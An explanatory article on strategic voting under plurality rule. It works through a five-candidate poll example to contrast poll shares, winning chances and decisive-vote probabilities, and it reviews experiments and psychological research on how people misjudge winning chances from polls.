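# How voters use poll standing in place of winning probabilities

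## A voter, a poll and three different quantities

In an election with more than two candidates, a voter's favourite may have no hope of winning. Voting for that favourite won't change the result, so the voter might do better to back a less preferred candidate who could win. Political scientists call it strategic or tactical voting when people consider the likely result as well as their own preferences. To vote this way, people have to judge who can win, and an opinion poll is often the best evidence they have.

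But a poll gives scores, and the voter has to judge chances of winning. Converting one into the other takes statistics that few people do in their heads. A voter can instead use poll standing (a candidate's score, share or rank in the poll), which is easy to read, as a proxy for the probability of winning. Decision theorists, psychologists and election researchers have studied what voters lose by this substitution, and whether it describes real voters better than models in which they calculate probabilities.

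Most of this work concerns plurality rule, under which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. This gives voters a strong reason to abandon a favourite who has no real chance of winning. Plurality elections tend to concentrate support on two candidates, a pattern known as Duverger's law. *Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) attributes this pattern to voters abandoning such favourites.

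It is not always obvious which two candidates lead in a constituency. Labour and the Conservatives took the top two places in 82% of British constituencies in 2017 and in almost half in 2024. Survation's *Who's in Second Place?* (2026) estimates that they would do so in just 10% if an election were held now. The estimate combines an online poll of 8,124 adults, about a dozen per constituency, with a statistical model that compensates for the small local samples. A voter who wants to know which local candidates are in contention has to rely on estimates like these.

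### The decision

*Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2019) describes one voter making one choice. The voter assigns each candidate a utility, a number for how much that candidate's victory would be worth. Both the order of these numbers and the sizes of the gaps between them matter. If several candidates tie for first place, the voter gets the average of their utilities. Before casting a single vote, the voter sees a poll listing how many votes each candidate can expect. The poll is non-binding, so nobody has to vote as it indicates.

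Their running example has five candidates, labelled q1 to q5 in the voter's order of preference, and a poll of 295 votes. The last column of the table shows each candidate's approximate chance of winning, calculated below.

| Candidate | Utility to the voter | Poll score | Poll share | Winning chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 40 | 25 | 8% | almost 0 |
| q2 | 30 | 70 | 24% | 0.01 |
| q3 | 20 | 20 | 7% | almost 0 |
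| q4 | 10 | 100 | 34% | 0.92 |
| q5 | 0 | 80 | 27% | 0.07 |

A truthful vote is a vote for the favourite, here q1. A compromise is a vote for a less preferred candidate because the favourite seems unable to win. This voter could plausibly compromise on q2, whom the voter likes nearly as much as q1 but who is 30 votes behind the leader, or on q4, who leads the poll but is worth only 10 to the voter.

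A vote for q3 or q5 is harder to defend. Fairstein and colleagues call a candidate dominated if the voter prefers some other candidate who is also higher in the poll. By that definition q2 dominates q3, with a higher utility and 50 more votes, and q4 dominates q5. Among the remaining candidates, q1, q2 and q4, the less preferred ones stand higher in the poll, so the voter must decide how much preference to give up for a better poll position.

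This sense of "dominated" depends on the poll, but an older one from game theory does not. In the older sense, an option is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse, whatever the other voters do, and sometimes does better. Under plurality, a vote for one's least preferred candidate is always weakly dominated, and Weigel and colleagues prove a matching result for voters who treat the poll as very slightly unreliable. A vote for q5 is dominated in both senses, but a vote for q3 is dominated only in the poll-based sense, because q3 could in principle tie with q5 and this voter would want to break that tie.

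A voter whose favourite is behind does not always gain by compromising. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, uses experimental elections with three candidates. In those elections, voting for the second choice could raise a participant's expected earnings only when the favourite came last in the poll. A favourite in second place can still win, so a voter who abandons it gives up a vote that might count. The case for compromise is much stronger in the five-candidate example, where q1 stands fourth, 75 votes behind the leader.

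### Share, winning chance and decisive-vote chance

Three numbers are in play for any candidate, and people readily mistake one for another.

The poll share is the simplest: the candidate's score divided by the total. It describes the sample, or at best the expected vote.

The winning chance is the probability that the candidate finishes first. It depends on the candidate's share, the rivals' shares and how far the result may stray from the poll. For two candidates, *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) gives it as 1 − Φ((0.5 − m)/s), where m is the expected vote share, s is the standard deviation of the error around it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Survey respondents in the study saw a hypothetical US Senate race in which an expected share of 55% corresponded to a winning chance of 87%. For the same share, the formula gives a chance of about 95% if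 the margin of error is six points, and near certainty if it is one point.

When a race is nearly even, a small change in vote share greatly changes the probability of winning. According to the blog post *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing* (2024), if 51.6% of the national two-party vote gave Kamala Harris an even chance in the US electoral college, 52% would have given her about a 60% chance. No poll can detect a shift of 0.4 points in the vote.

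Many people do not distinguish between a candidate's expected vote share and the candidate's chance of winning. When Westwood and colleagues asked 4,151 respondents for both, 38% gave the same number twice. This includes the 17% of all respondents who answered 50% to both questions, which is right for a tied race. About a fifth of respondents gave matching answers other than 50%.

The decisive-vote chance, also called the pivot probability, is the probability that one more vote makes or breaks a tie for first place between two particular candidates. It is tiny in large elections. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated it for the 2008 US presidential election. They multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for an electoral college win by the probability that the vote there would be tied if the state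 were necessary. The average was 1 in 60 million. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter.

Toby Ord's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) derives a lower bound on the chance that one vote decides a single-level election. It calculates the bound from the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, assuming only that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. Under that assumption, the chance of a decisive vote cannot be much below one divided by the number of voters unless the result is a foregone conclusion.

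A candidate's chance of winning and the chance that one extra vote for that candidate is decisive can move in opposite directions. As a front-runner's chance of winning approaches certainty, a tie becomes less likely, and an extra vote for the front-runner becomes as unlikely to change the result as an extra vote for a candidate with no hope of winning. A voter who maximizes expected utility therefore considers the chance of casting a decisive vote between each pair of candidates, and has no direct use for chances of winning. The small size of these decisive-vote chances does not affect which candidate to vote for. If they all shrank by the same factor, the best vote would stay the same, and only the reason to vote at all would weaken.

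### The winning chances in the example

Calculating winning chances from the poll requires an assumption about how votes relate to it. In their experiments, Fairstein and colleagues generated election results by drawing each of the other votes independently, with the poll shares as probabilities. In the example, this means that each of 295 voters picks q4 with probability 100/295, q5 with probability 80/295, and so on.

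The chance that q5 overtakes q4 depends on D, q4's lead over q5 in the final count. Each vote adds 1 to D with probability 0.339, subtracts 1 with probability 0.271, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

- The expected lead is 100 − 80 = 20 votes.
- The variance contributed by one vote is 0.339 + 0.271 − (0.339 − 0.271)², or about 0.606. Over 295 votes that makes about 179.
- The standard deviation is the square root of 179, about 13.4 votes.
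- For q5 to pass q4, the lead has to fall from 20 to below zero, which is 20/13.4 = 1.5 standard deviations under its expected value.

About 6.7% of a normal distribution lies that far down, so q5 overtakes q4 with a probability of roughly 0.07. When that happens, q5 has nearly always beaten q2 as well, so its chance of winning is also about 0.07.

The same steps for q2 give an expected deficit of 30 votes, a standard deviation of 12.9, and a probability of about 0.01. The deficit is more than seven standard deviations for q1 and about eight for q3, so each has a chance well under one in a billion. Subtracting 0.067 and 0.010 from 1 leaves about 0.92 for q4. This is slightly too low because it double-counts draws in which both rivals pass q4, but the error is less than a percentage point.

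The top three candidates have poll shares of 34%, 27% and 24%, and winning chances of 92%, 7% and 1%. The leader's share is a quarter larger than that of q5, but its winning chance is about thirteen times as large. Poll standing ranks the candidates correctly here, but it greatly understates the gaps between their winning chances and makes the election look like a three-way race. A single vote is decisive between q4 and q5, meaning that it makes or breaks a tie for first, in only about 2 draws out of 100.

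The chances become more lopsided as the number of voters grows, even if the shares stay the same, and someone who looks only at percentages would miss this. With ten times as many voters, the expected lead grows tenfold but its standard deviation grows only by a factor of about 3.2, so q5's chance of catching q4 drops to about one in a million.

Assuming independent draws also makes polls look more accurate than they are. Surugue and Destercke (2026), in *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, give two reasons why real scores are uncertain. Pollsters can question only some of the voters, and voters may not have made up their minds. Polls have other errors too, and Westwood and colleagues cite evidence that the total error of election polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report. Doubling the standard deviation in the example raises q5's chance of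 overtaking q4 from 0.07 to about 0.23. The figure of 0.92 for q4 is therefore correct under the example's assumptions, but a real voter looking at the same poll would have good reason to be less sure. Participants in the experiments were in a similar position, because they knew that the poll was inaccurate but nobody told them the distribution behind it.

### Bounded rationality and three families of model

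Herbert Simon introduced the term bounded rationality for decision-making by agents with limited information and limited powers of calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the economist's perfect maximizer with behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that people actually have. One of his illustrations was chess, where an exact solution would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon proposed a heuristic called satisficing, which means choosing the first option that is good enough. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. On the classical view, a heuristic saves effort but causes more errors. Gigerenzer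 and Gaissmaier object that the assumptions behind supposedly rational models often fail in practice, so how well a heuristic performs has to be tested. Treating a candidate's poll standing as their chance of winning is a heuristic in this sense, because it ignores the size of the electorate and the error in the poll.

Fairstein and colleagues sort models of strategic voting into three families. In expected-utility models, the voter has a probability distribution over the other votes and chooses the vote that maximizes expected utility. In the second family, the voter still chooses rationally but has simpler beliefs, for instance a set of results considered possible, without probabilities. Fairstein and colleagues use the term "bounded rationality" only for this family, which is a narrower use than Simon's. In heuristic models, the voter need not choose rationally and instead applies a rule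 of thumb to the poll and their own preferences.

Every model in their comparison takes a set of utilities and a poll and returns one candidate, so the models' predictions can be tested against the same votes. Even in the five-candidate example, the predicted vote depends on the model and its settings. It can be q1, q2 or q4, but never q3 or q5.

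## What the exact calculation requires

The calculus of voting is an expected-utility model based on the chance that a single vote will be decisive. The voter works out how likely each pair of candidates is to nearly tie for first place, weights each chance by what is at stake, and picks the vote with the highest expected utility.

### From a poll to a vote

The voter first needs a probability for every possible result. Fairstein and colleagues calculate these with a multinomial distribution, which gives the probability of each result under the independent draws described above. With five candidates and 295 votes, there are about 326 million possible results.

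The next step is to find the decisive-vote chance for each pair of candidates. For example, q4 is expected to lead q5 by 20 votes, with a standard deviation of 13.4, so the normal approximation gives an exact tie a probability of about 0.0097. In roughly 4% of those ties, q2 has more votes than either, so breaking the tie would not change the winner. Excluding these cases lowers the probability to 0.0094. One more vote also matters when its candidate is a single vote behind, which about doubles the probability to 0.019. Of the ten pairs among the five candidates, only three have a chance large enough to count in this example.

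| Pair | Decisive-vote chance | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| q4 and q5 | 0.019 | 10 |
| q2 and q4 | 0.0024 | 20 |
| q2 and q5 | 0.0006 | 30 |
| Any pair with q1 or q3 | almost 0 | 10 to 40 |

In the last step, the voter takes each candidate c and, for every rival r, multiplies the decisive-vote chance between r and c by u(c) − u(r), the utility gained if c wins instead of r. The voter then adds up these products to get a total for c.

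- q4: 0.019 × (10 − 0) + 0.0024 × (10 − 30) = 0.14
- q2: 0.0024 × (30 − 10) + 0.0006 × (30 − 0) = 0.07
- q5: 0.019 × (0 − 10) + 0.0006 × (0 − 30) = −0.21
- q1 and q3: almost 0

The best vote is q4, a candidate worth only 10 to this voter. A vote for q4 has a drawback, because in some near-ties it would defeat q2, whom the voter likes better. But near-ties between q4 and q5 are about eight times as common, and that outweighs the smaller utility gap. A truthful vote for q1 does no harm and almost no good. (Strictly, making or breaking a tie is worth half the utility gap, since a tie pays the average. Halving every sum leaves the ranking as it was.)

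Since only the relative sizes of these chances matter, Robert Weber's *Approval Voting* describes the voter's beliefs with "close-race" probabilities. A pair's close-race probability is the chance that, if some two candidates are nearly tied, they are that pair. In the example, these probabilities are about 86%, 11% and 3%. The paper also points out that, under plurality, a voter could have reason to vote for any candidate except the least preferred, depending on which close races seem most likely.

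### Why the winning chance is the wrong input

A voter who skips the pairs and multiplies each candidate's utility by that candidate's chance of winning can easily pick the wrong candidate. In the running example, this gives 9.2 for q4 and 0.3 for q2, so the voter happens to pick the right one.

Suppose a poll of 100 votes gives 60 to q2, 30 to q1 and 10 to q3, and the voter's utilities are 10 for q1, 5 for q2 and 0 for q3. If votes are drawn independently, q2 is almost certain to win, and q1 wins less than one time in a thousand. Utility multiplied by the chance of winning is nearly 5 for q2 and less than 0.01 for q1, so the case for voting for q2 seems overwhelming.

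Yet q2 doesn't need the vote. The only near-tie with any real probability is between q2 and q1, and in that case a vote for q2 would help to defeat q1, the voter's favourite. The sum for q2 is therefore negative, and under the calculus of voting the voter should vote truthfully for q1.

### When the top two are enough

For most large electorates, the long sum reduces to a single comparison. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Ghalme and Meir, 2024) describes how the chance of a tie between two candidates depends on the number of voters, n. If the candidates are exactly level in expectation, the chance falls slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. If either is ahead, it falls exponentially, and a wider expected gap makes it fall faster. As the electorate grows, a tie in the closest race for first place therefore soon becomes far more likely than any other tie for first.

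In the example, with 295 voters, a near-tie between q4 and q5 is about eight times as likely as one between q2 and q4. With ten times as many voters and the same shares, the ratio is several million. The voter can then ignore q2 and choose between the two leaders, which is the k-pragmatist rule with k = 2.

The shortcut can fail when second and third place are close and the electorate is small. Suppose there are 100 voters, and the poll shows 40 for q3, 31 for q2 and 29 for q1. One voter has utilities of 10 for q1, 5 for q2 and 0 for q3. The two leaders are q3 and q2, so if this voter uses the shortcut, they vote for q2 instead of q1, their favorite. The chance that a single vote is decisive is about 0.042 between q2 and q3, 0.025 between q1 and q3, and 0.008 between q1 and q2.

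- q1: 0.025 × 10 + 0.008 × 5 = 0.29
- q2: 0.042 × 5 − 0.008 × 5 = 0.17

The exact calculation favours the truthful vote by a wide margin. The voter's favourite is less likely than q2 to be in a close race with the leader, but a win for the favourite in that race would be worth twice as much to the voter. With 10,000 voters and the same shares, the race between q2 and q3 outweighs the others, and the shortcut gives the right answer again.

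A large electorate makes the less likely races negligible only if the poll shares are treated as the true probabilities. In *Altruism and Voting*, a theoretical paper on turnout, the chance of casting a decisive vote generally falls exponentially with the number of voters, n, when the candidates' support is known, but only in proportion to 1/n when support is uncertain. In the uncertain case, the chances for different pairs of candidates shrink at the same rate, so the less likely races don't become negligible as the electorate grows. A voter who doubts the poll therefore has reason to consider the third candidate even in an electorate of millions.

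### From turnout to voting equilibria

The calculus of voting began as a theory of whether to vote. Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that a rational citizen compares the cost of voting with a benefit that arises only if the vote is decisive. In a large electorate the benefit is almost always too small, which is the paradox of voting. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook extended the argument in 1968 by adding a term for civic duty. Meir and Ghalme write the condition for voting as pV + D ≥ G in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025), where p is the chance that the vote is decisive, V is the benefit if one's candidate wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and G is the cost of voting.

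Critics complained that D made the theory a tautology, since it says only that people vote because they get something out of voting. Ordeshook (2006), in a retrospective with the same title as the original article, *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, replies that nobody objects when hunger is given as the reason for entering a restaurant. He also says that the duty term was never the main purpose. He and his coauthor had wanted to show that people respond sensibly to how competitive an election is, though he concedes that their data on this were weak.

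With two candidates, anyone who votes at all votes for the one they prefer. When there are three or more, each voter's best choice depends on which races are likely to be close, which in turn depends on how everyone votes. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which people vote in line with their preferences and their beliefs about which races are likely to be close, and the result is consistent with those beliefs. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

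Weber describes an example from this work with three candidates and three groups of voters.

| Group | Share of voters | Utility of candidate 1 | Utility of candidate 2 | Utility of candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Groups A and B form a majority that would be content with either candidate 1 or candidate 2. Plurality rule has three equilibria here. In the first, both groups vote for candidate 1, who wins, and voters expect a close race only between candidates 1 and 3. The second is the same with candidate 2 in place of candidate 1. In the third, everyone votes truthfully and candidate 3 wins with 40%. Candidates 1 and 2 are tied, so they are equally likely to be in a close race with candidate 3, and a member of group A gains slightly more by helping candidate 1 than by helping candidate 2.

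The top-two shortcut fails in this third equilibrium no matter how many people vote, because no single candidate is in second place. Weber recounts a real example of this outcome from New York's 1970 US Senate election, in which two candidates split the liberal vote and the Conservative won with 39%.

An exact tie for second place is unlikely in a real election, though. Myatt (2007) discusses the same New York race and notes that in earlier models, either the weaker challenger's supporters all desert or the two challengers tie exactly. In Myatt's model, voters have only imperfect information about the candidates' support, and the trailing challenger loses some votes to strategic voting but keeps the rest, which fits actual results better. A voter can therefore maximize expected utility exactly and still vote for a third-placed favourite, if the information about who is third is poor enough.

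### The same calculation with looser beliefs

The exact calculation requires a voter to form a belief about which races may be close, then make the choice that maximizes expected utility given that belief. Several models keep the maximization but relax the requirements on the belief.

In Fairstein and colleagues' model, the voter uses the poll shares but calculates as if η (eta) people were voting. The calculation is exact when η equals the true number of voters. A smaller η makes the voter overestimate the chance of casting a decisive vote, and a larger η makes the voter underestimate it. In the running example, they report that the voter chooses q4 when η is 10,000 and q2 when η is 8.

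The best choice switches from q4 to q2 because eight draws are too few to separate the candidates. The expected lead of q4 over q2 is less than one vote, with a standard deviation of about two. A vote for q4 is therefore nearly as likely to defeat q2, which loses the voter 20, as to defeat q5, which gains 10. This makes the expected gain from voting for q4 negative.

By the normal approximation, the best vote changes from q4 to q2 once η falls to a little above 200, which is not far below the true 295 and a much less odd belief than an electorate of eight. A low η can also represent distrust of the poll, since a smaller sample spreads the possible results more widely. Doubling the standard deviation of the vote shares, to match the total error that Westwood and colleagues cite for real election polls, has the same effect as reducing η to about 74, and a voter who did that would clearly choose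 q2. The answer of q4 is exact only if the poll is as accurate as independent draws would make it. Even with a flexible η, the model predicted individual votes less well than a simpler rule in Fairstein and colleagues' experiments.

In *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2003) replace the public poll with a tiny private one. Each voter learns how two or three other people are voting and assumes the whole electorate is divided in the same way. The voter abandons their favourite only if the sample shows a tie between two other candidates. A sampling equilibrium is a pattern of voting that stays the same when everyone responds to random samples drawn from it.

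Their main case has a left, a centre and a right candidate, and each voter samples two others. A supporter of the left votes for the centre after meeting one centre voter and one right voter, and otherwise votes truthfully. Supporters of the right follow the mirror-image rule, and supporters of the centre always vote for the centre. If left and right are equally strong, the centre candidate wins when more than one voter in seven genuinely supports the centre. At exactly one in seven, two-ninths of the left and right supporters compromise by voting for the centre, which ends up with a third of the vote. If supporters of the centre may compromise too, the threshold rises to one in five.

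Osborne and Rubinstein also apply the idea to turnout, using a model with two candidates in which people vote only if their sample is tied. A sample of two abstainers counts as a tie. With samples of two, about 42% of people vote when the electorate is evenly divided, and about 38% when almost everyone supports the same candidate. These rates do not fall as the electorate grows, because the voters never consider its size. The model therefore avoids the paradox of voting, but it assumes that people draw a firm conclusion from two acquaintances.

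Meir and Ghalme generalize this approach to abstention in two-candidate elections. People still vote only if their perceived chance of being decisive is at least equal to their cost of voting. That perceived chance can be almost any function of expected turnout and expected margin that does not rise with either. The function's important property is how it behaves when the expected margin is zero.

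If the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote approaches zero as the electorate grows, even when a tie is expected, as the true chance does, then in the limit only people with no cost of voting turn out. If it instead approaches zero for every positive margin but stays above some fixed level for an expected tie, there are equilibria in which many people vote and the two sides turn out in nearly equal numbers. In the stable equilibria, a small rise in turnout widens the margin, so people with higher costs see less point in voting and drop out. If turnout falls, the margin narrows and some of them return.

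In these equilibria, the more popular candidate can lose no matter how large the population is. Meir and Ghalme give an example in which 60% of the population supports candidate A, and the perceived chance of being decisive falls in proportion to the expected margin and to the square root of turnout. As the population grows, A's probability of winning approaches 0.952 rather than 1, because abstentions keep the race close.

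Such beliefs are not needed to explain why people vote. In *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, Myatt (2015) models fully rational voters who are unsure how popular each candidate is, and finds that turnout is substantial. Supporters of the apparent underdog vote at a higher rate in the model, which partly offsets the leader's advantage. Laboratory experiments can test this last prediction.

### Do people act on decisive-vote chances?

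In a real election, nobody can observe how likely a voter thinks their vote is to decide the result, or how much the outcome is worth to them. In the laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs and ask participants what they believe. Two experiments used this method to study the decision to turn out. Both had only two sides, so they test whether people consider the chance of casting a decisive vote at all, but cannot show how people choose among three or more candidates.

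Duffy and Tavits, in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions* (2008), divided each group of 20 students into two teams of ten. In each of 20 rounds, a student could buy a token for $0.18, and each member of the team with more tokens received $1. Buying a token stood for voting, although the instructions never mentioned elections. Before each round, the experimenters announced which team would win a tie. In four of the seven sessions, students also stated the probability that their own decision would be decisive, and earned up to $0.10 for accuracy under a scoring rule that rewards honest answers. Because the prize is $1 and a token costs $0.18, a student who maximizes expected earnings buys one only when that probability is above 0.18.

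The students overestimated how often their decisions would be decisive. Their average estimate was 33%, but the actual rate was 14.9%. The gap narrowed with experience but mostly remained. Their behaviour also followed their stated beliefs only loosely. Of those who gave a probability above the 0.18 threshold, 52% bought a token, compared with 40% of those below it.

Beliefs did have some effect. In a statistical model with other influences held constant, the predicted probability of buying a token rose from 0.15 for a student who saw no chance of being decisive to 0.34 for one who was certain of it. The theory predicts a jump from 0 to 1. Differences in attitudes to risk, which Duffy and Tavits did not measure, could account for part of the shortfall. But the students had little reason to follow the theory more closely, because they earned about 8% more than they would have by strictly applying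 the threshold to their inflated beliefs.

*What Makes Voters Turn Out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, 2017) examined whether turnout is highest when people expect a close result and falls both when they expect their side to lose by a wide margin and when they expect it to win by one. It should follow this pattern, because a vote is equally unlikely to be decisive in either lopsided case. An experiment that compares only close elections with lopsided ones cannot detect whether turnout falls in both directions.

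The experiment divided 198 people into 22 groups of nine, and each group held 20 elections between red and blue. A coin toss chose between two jars, one with two-thirds red balls and the other with two-thirds blue. Each person drew a ball from the chosen jar, with replacement, and its colour became their preferred colour. They received $2 if that colour won, and voting cost 25 or 50 cents. In some groups, people knew only their own colour. In others, they also learned which jar was in use, and in others they held a poll among themselves. Everyone predicted the vote before deciding whether to take part, and a correct prediction could earn a $10 bonus.

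The groups that knew the jar give the clearest comparison with theory, because their members knew which colour a majority was likely to favour.

| Cost of voting | Preferred colour | Predicted turnout | Observed turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | Likely majority | 70% | 63% |
| 25 cents | Likely minority | 100% | 38% |
| 50 cents | Likely majority | 19% | 52% |
| 50 cents | Likely minority | 39% | 27% |

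In theory, the minority should have voted more than the majority at both costs, but it voted less. Most earlier experiments had found the same. In the exception that Agranov and colleagues cite, a 2007 study by David Levine and Thomas Palfrey, the minority did vote more, but only by a few percentage points.

The pattern is the same when participants are grouped by the result they predicted. Among those who expected their colour to lose by two votes or more, turnout was between 22% and 29%, depending on how much information the group had. Among those who expected a close result, it was higher, as the theory predicts, at between 46% and 62%. But among those who expected to win comfortably, turnout in the last ten rounds was still between 50% and 55%, statistically no different from turnout in close elections.

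Mistaken beliefs cannot explain this, because people in the groups that held a poll or knew the jar made fairly accurate predictions. Agranov and colleagues also used each person's predictions to infer the chance that their vote would be decisive. In the groups that held a poll, 56% voted when that chance was between 0.25 and 0.35, but only 25% voted when it was above 0.95.

Agranov and colleagues argue that risk aversion, loss aversion, regret and concern for the group's welfare do not fit the pattern either. They favour the explanation that people get some satisfaction from voting for the winner, and a model that includes this benefit accounts for much of their data. They point to a 2003 survey of 8,907 Brazilians, in which 13% agreed that they always vote for the probable winner.

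## How people turn a poll score into a judged chance of winning

Few voters calculate a candidate's chance of winning or the chance that their own vote will be decisive, but most have some idea of who can win. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a general account of how people form such ideas. In later experiments, researchers showed people vote shares and forecasts and measured how well they converted one into the other.

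### Judging by resemblance

In *Subjective Probability* (1972), Kahneman and Tversky describe a heuristic called representativeness, in which people judge how likely an event or sample is by how similar it is to the population it comes from and how well it reflects the main features of the process that produced it. This works when greater resemblance means higher probability, but fails when something such as sample size changes the probability without changing the resemblance.

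In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 undergraduates about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. The students had to say which hospital would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, which 21 students chose. Another 21 chose the larger one, and 53 said the numbers would be about the same.

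If boys and girls are equally likely, the smaller hospital should have about 55 days a year when more than 60% of babies are boys, and the larger one about 25, because the share of boys varies more in small samples. Most students seem to have judged by how close 60% is to an even split, which is the same for both hospitals. In a related study, people gave the same probability that the average height of a group of men would exceed six feet, whether the group had 10, 100 or 1,000 members.

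Another of their problems is closer to reading a poll. An urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of them one colour and one-third the other. One person draws five balls and gets four red and one white, while a second draws 20 and gets 12 red and eight white. The odds that the urn is mainly red are 8 to 1 for the first person and 16 to 1 for the second. Each red ball doubles the odds and each white ball halves them, so the odds depend on the difference between the two counts, which is three in the small sample and four in the large one. Yet most people think the first person has much better evidence that the urn is mainly red, because 80% of that sample is red and only 60% of the other.

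Someone who reads a poll this way looks at the percentages and overlooks the number of votes behind them. In the running example, if there were ten times as many voters, such a person would still give q5 the same chance of overtaking q4, although the actual chance would be far smaller.

### From resemblance to poll scores

Fairstein and colleagues use this research to defend their own model of voting, which replaces a candidate's chance of winning with attainability, a number computed from the candidate's poll share. They admit that the model looks irrational next to the calculus of voting, because the voter considers each candidate separately instead of each possible tie, and goes from the score to a judgment without calculating probabilities. They answer that people often replace such calculations with something easier, such as how representative an event is, and suggest that voters use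 a candidate's poll score in the same way.

Some of Fairstein and colleagues' participants described strategies consistent with judging chances from poll scores. One chose between their first and second preferences and leaned towards whichever "appeared to have the highest probability of winning", although the screen showed poll scores and no probabilities. Fairstein and colleagues also replaced attainability in the model with the true winning probability, and the new version predicted votes no better. If participants had been good at estimating probabilities, the true figures should have helped. This result only weakly supports the idea that people judge chances from the scores, because the new version may have predicted votes just as well.

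They also suggest a more direct test for future experiments, in which researchers would make a candidate more prominent without adding votes, for instance with graphics. If people judge chances by whatever stands out, they should then vote as if that candidate had become more likely to win. The existing experiments cannot separate the effect of prominence from the effect of votes, because the poll appeared as a bar chart and the candidate with the most votes always had the tallest bar. A good test would also ask participants to judge each candidate's chance of winning, because a brightly coloured bar might attract careless votes without changing anyone's mind about who can win.

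### Answering an easier question

The prediction about prominence does not fit representativeness well. Colouring a candidate's bar only brings that candidate to mind more easily, without making their victory resemble the poll more closely.

The theory of attribute substitution, which Kahneman developed with Shane Frederick and set out in his 2002 Nobel lecture, covers both cases. According to the theory, someone who has to judge a quantity that does not come readily to mind instead judges a related one that does, usually without noticing. Representativeness is one of many examples, in which people judge similarity in place of probability.

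Researchers test for substitution by asking one group about the hard quantity and another about the easy one, then comparing the answers. In the best-known case, graduate students in psychology read a sketch of a fictitious student, Tom W., who was orderly, intelligent and uncreative. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each. The two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.97. The rankings should have differed greatly, because the researchers had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields and told participants that it came from unreliable tests.

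A study of basketball is a closer parallel to poll reading. Participants estimated the probability that the home team would win each of 20 games, and later rated the teams' strength on a scale where the strongest team in the tournament scored 100. The judged probabilities correlated 0.99 with the teams' relative strengths. Kahneman calls this a "relative strength heuristic". A poll makes the heuristic even easier to use because it already provides a measure of strength.

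Kahneman concedes that people asked who will win a game might reasonably think they are being asked which team is stronger. The correlation also comes from averages, which hide differences between people. It shows only that the two sets of numbers rise together in a nearly straight line, so the judged probabilities could still be much too high or too low.

In *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment*, Bar-Hillel (1984) reviewed the evidence and concluded that neglect of sample size and base rates is separate from representativeness. People often leave both out of a probability judgment but still consider them when they say how confident they are in it. A voter might give a candidate the same chance of winning after a poll of 300 people as after a poll of 3,000, but feel surer of that answer after the larger poll.

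Representativeness explains why people expect the result to look like the poll. In a study Tversky and Kahneman describe, people read about a single lesson by a student teacher. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The two sets of ratings were identical, although one lesson is poor evidence about a career. But a voter who expects the result to match the poll still has to turn a share of the vote into a chance of winning. Using the vote share as the chance of winning is attribute substitution, which doesn't require a judgment of resemblance.

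### How far off the conversion is

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, measured how people convert between a candidate's vote share and chance of winning. They recruited 1,244 people online and used forecasts from FiveThirtyEight, a website that combines polls. Some participants saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning and estimated the site's forecast of her vote share. The others saw the vote share and estimated the chance. Participants estimated the site's forecasts instead of making their own because people's preferences tend to distort their predictions.

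Participants who saw Clinton's vote share, 52.7% on average, estimated her chance of winning at 59%, compared with the site's 74%. Those who saw her chance of winning, 75% on average, estimated her vote share at 61%, when the site had it below 53%. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* describes a case from this research in which the forecast was 53% of the vote and an 85% chance of winning. People shown one of these numbers guessed 62%, on average, for the other.

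Urminsky and colleagues call this the chance-margin discrepancy. FiveThirtyEight's 74% came from a disputed model, and the participants may have been the better forecasters, so the researchers set a problem with a known solution. A jar held 99 marbles, some red and some green, with every possible number of reds equally likely. A statistician drew 20 marbles, returning each one before the next draw, and calculated both the expected lead of red over green and the chance that red was in the majority. The 197 participants saw one of these figures and estimated the other, with a bonus of up to $1 for accuracy.

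For expected leads of 9, 18, 27 and 36 marbles, the correct chances were 67%, 81%, 91% and 96%. Participants who saw the lead gave too low a chance in all four cases, and those who saw the chance gave too large a lead. Because these errors occurred with marbles, a fault in the election model cannot be the whole explanation.

The misreading also affected how people bet. In another experiment, 418 people could bet up to $5 on a professional basketball game. When one team had a 91% chance of winning, people who saw that figure bet $2.39 more on the favourite than on the underdog, while people who saw the equivalent forecast of a 14-point lead bet only $1.62 more. When the favourite's chance was 56%, the format made no significant difference.

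Westwood and colleagues found a similar pattern in their hypothetical Senate race. Respondents saw a vote share, a chance of winning, or both for a candidate who shared their views. The table compares their judgments with those of Urminsky and colleagues' participants.

| Study | Forecast people saw | Equivalent chance | Average judged chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urminsky and colleagues | 52.7% of the vote | 74% | 59% |
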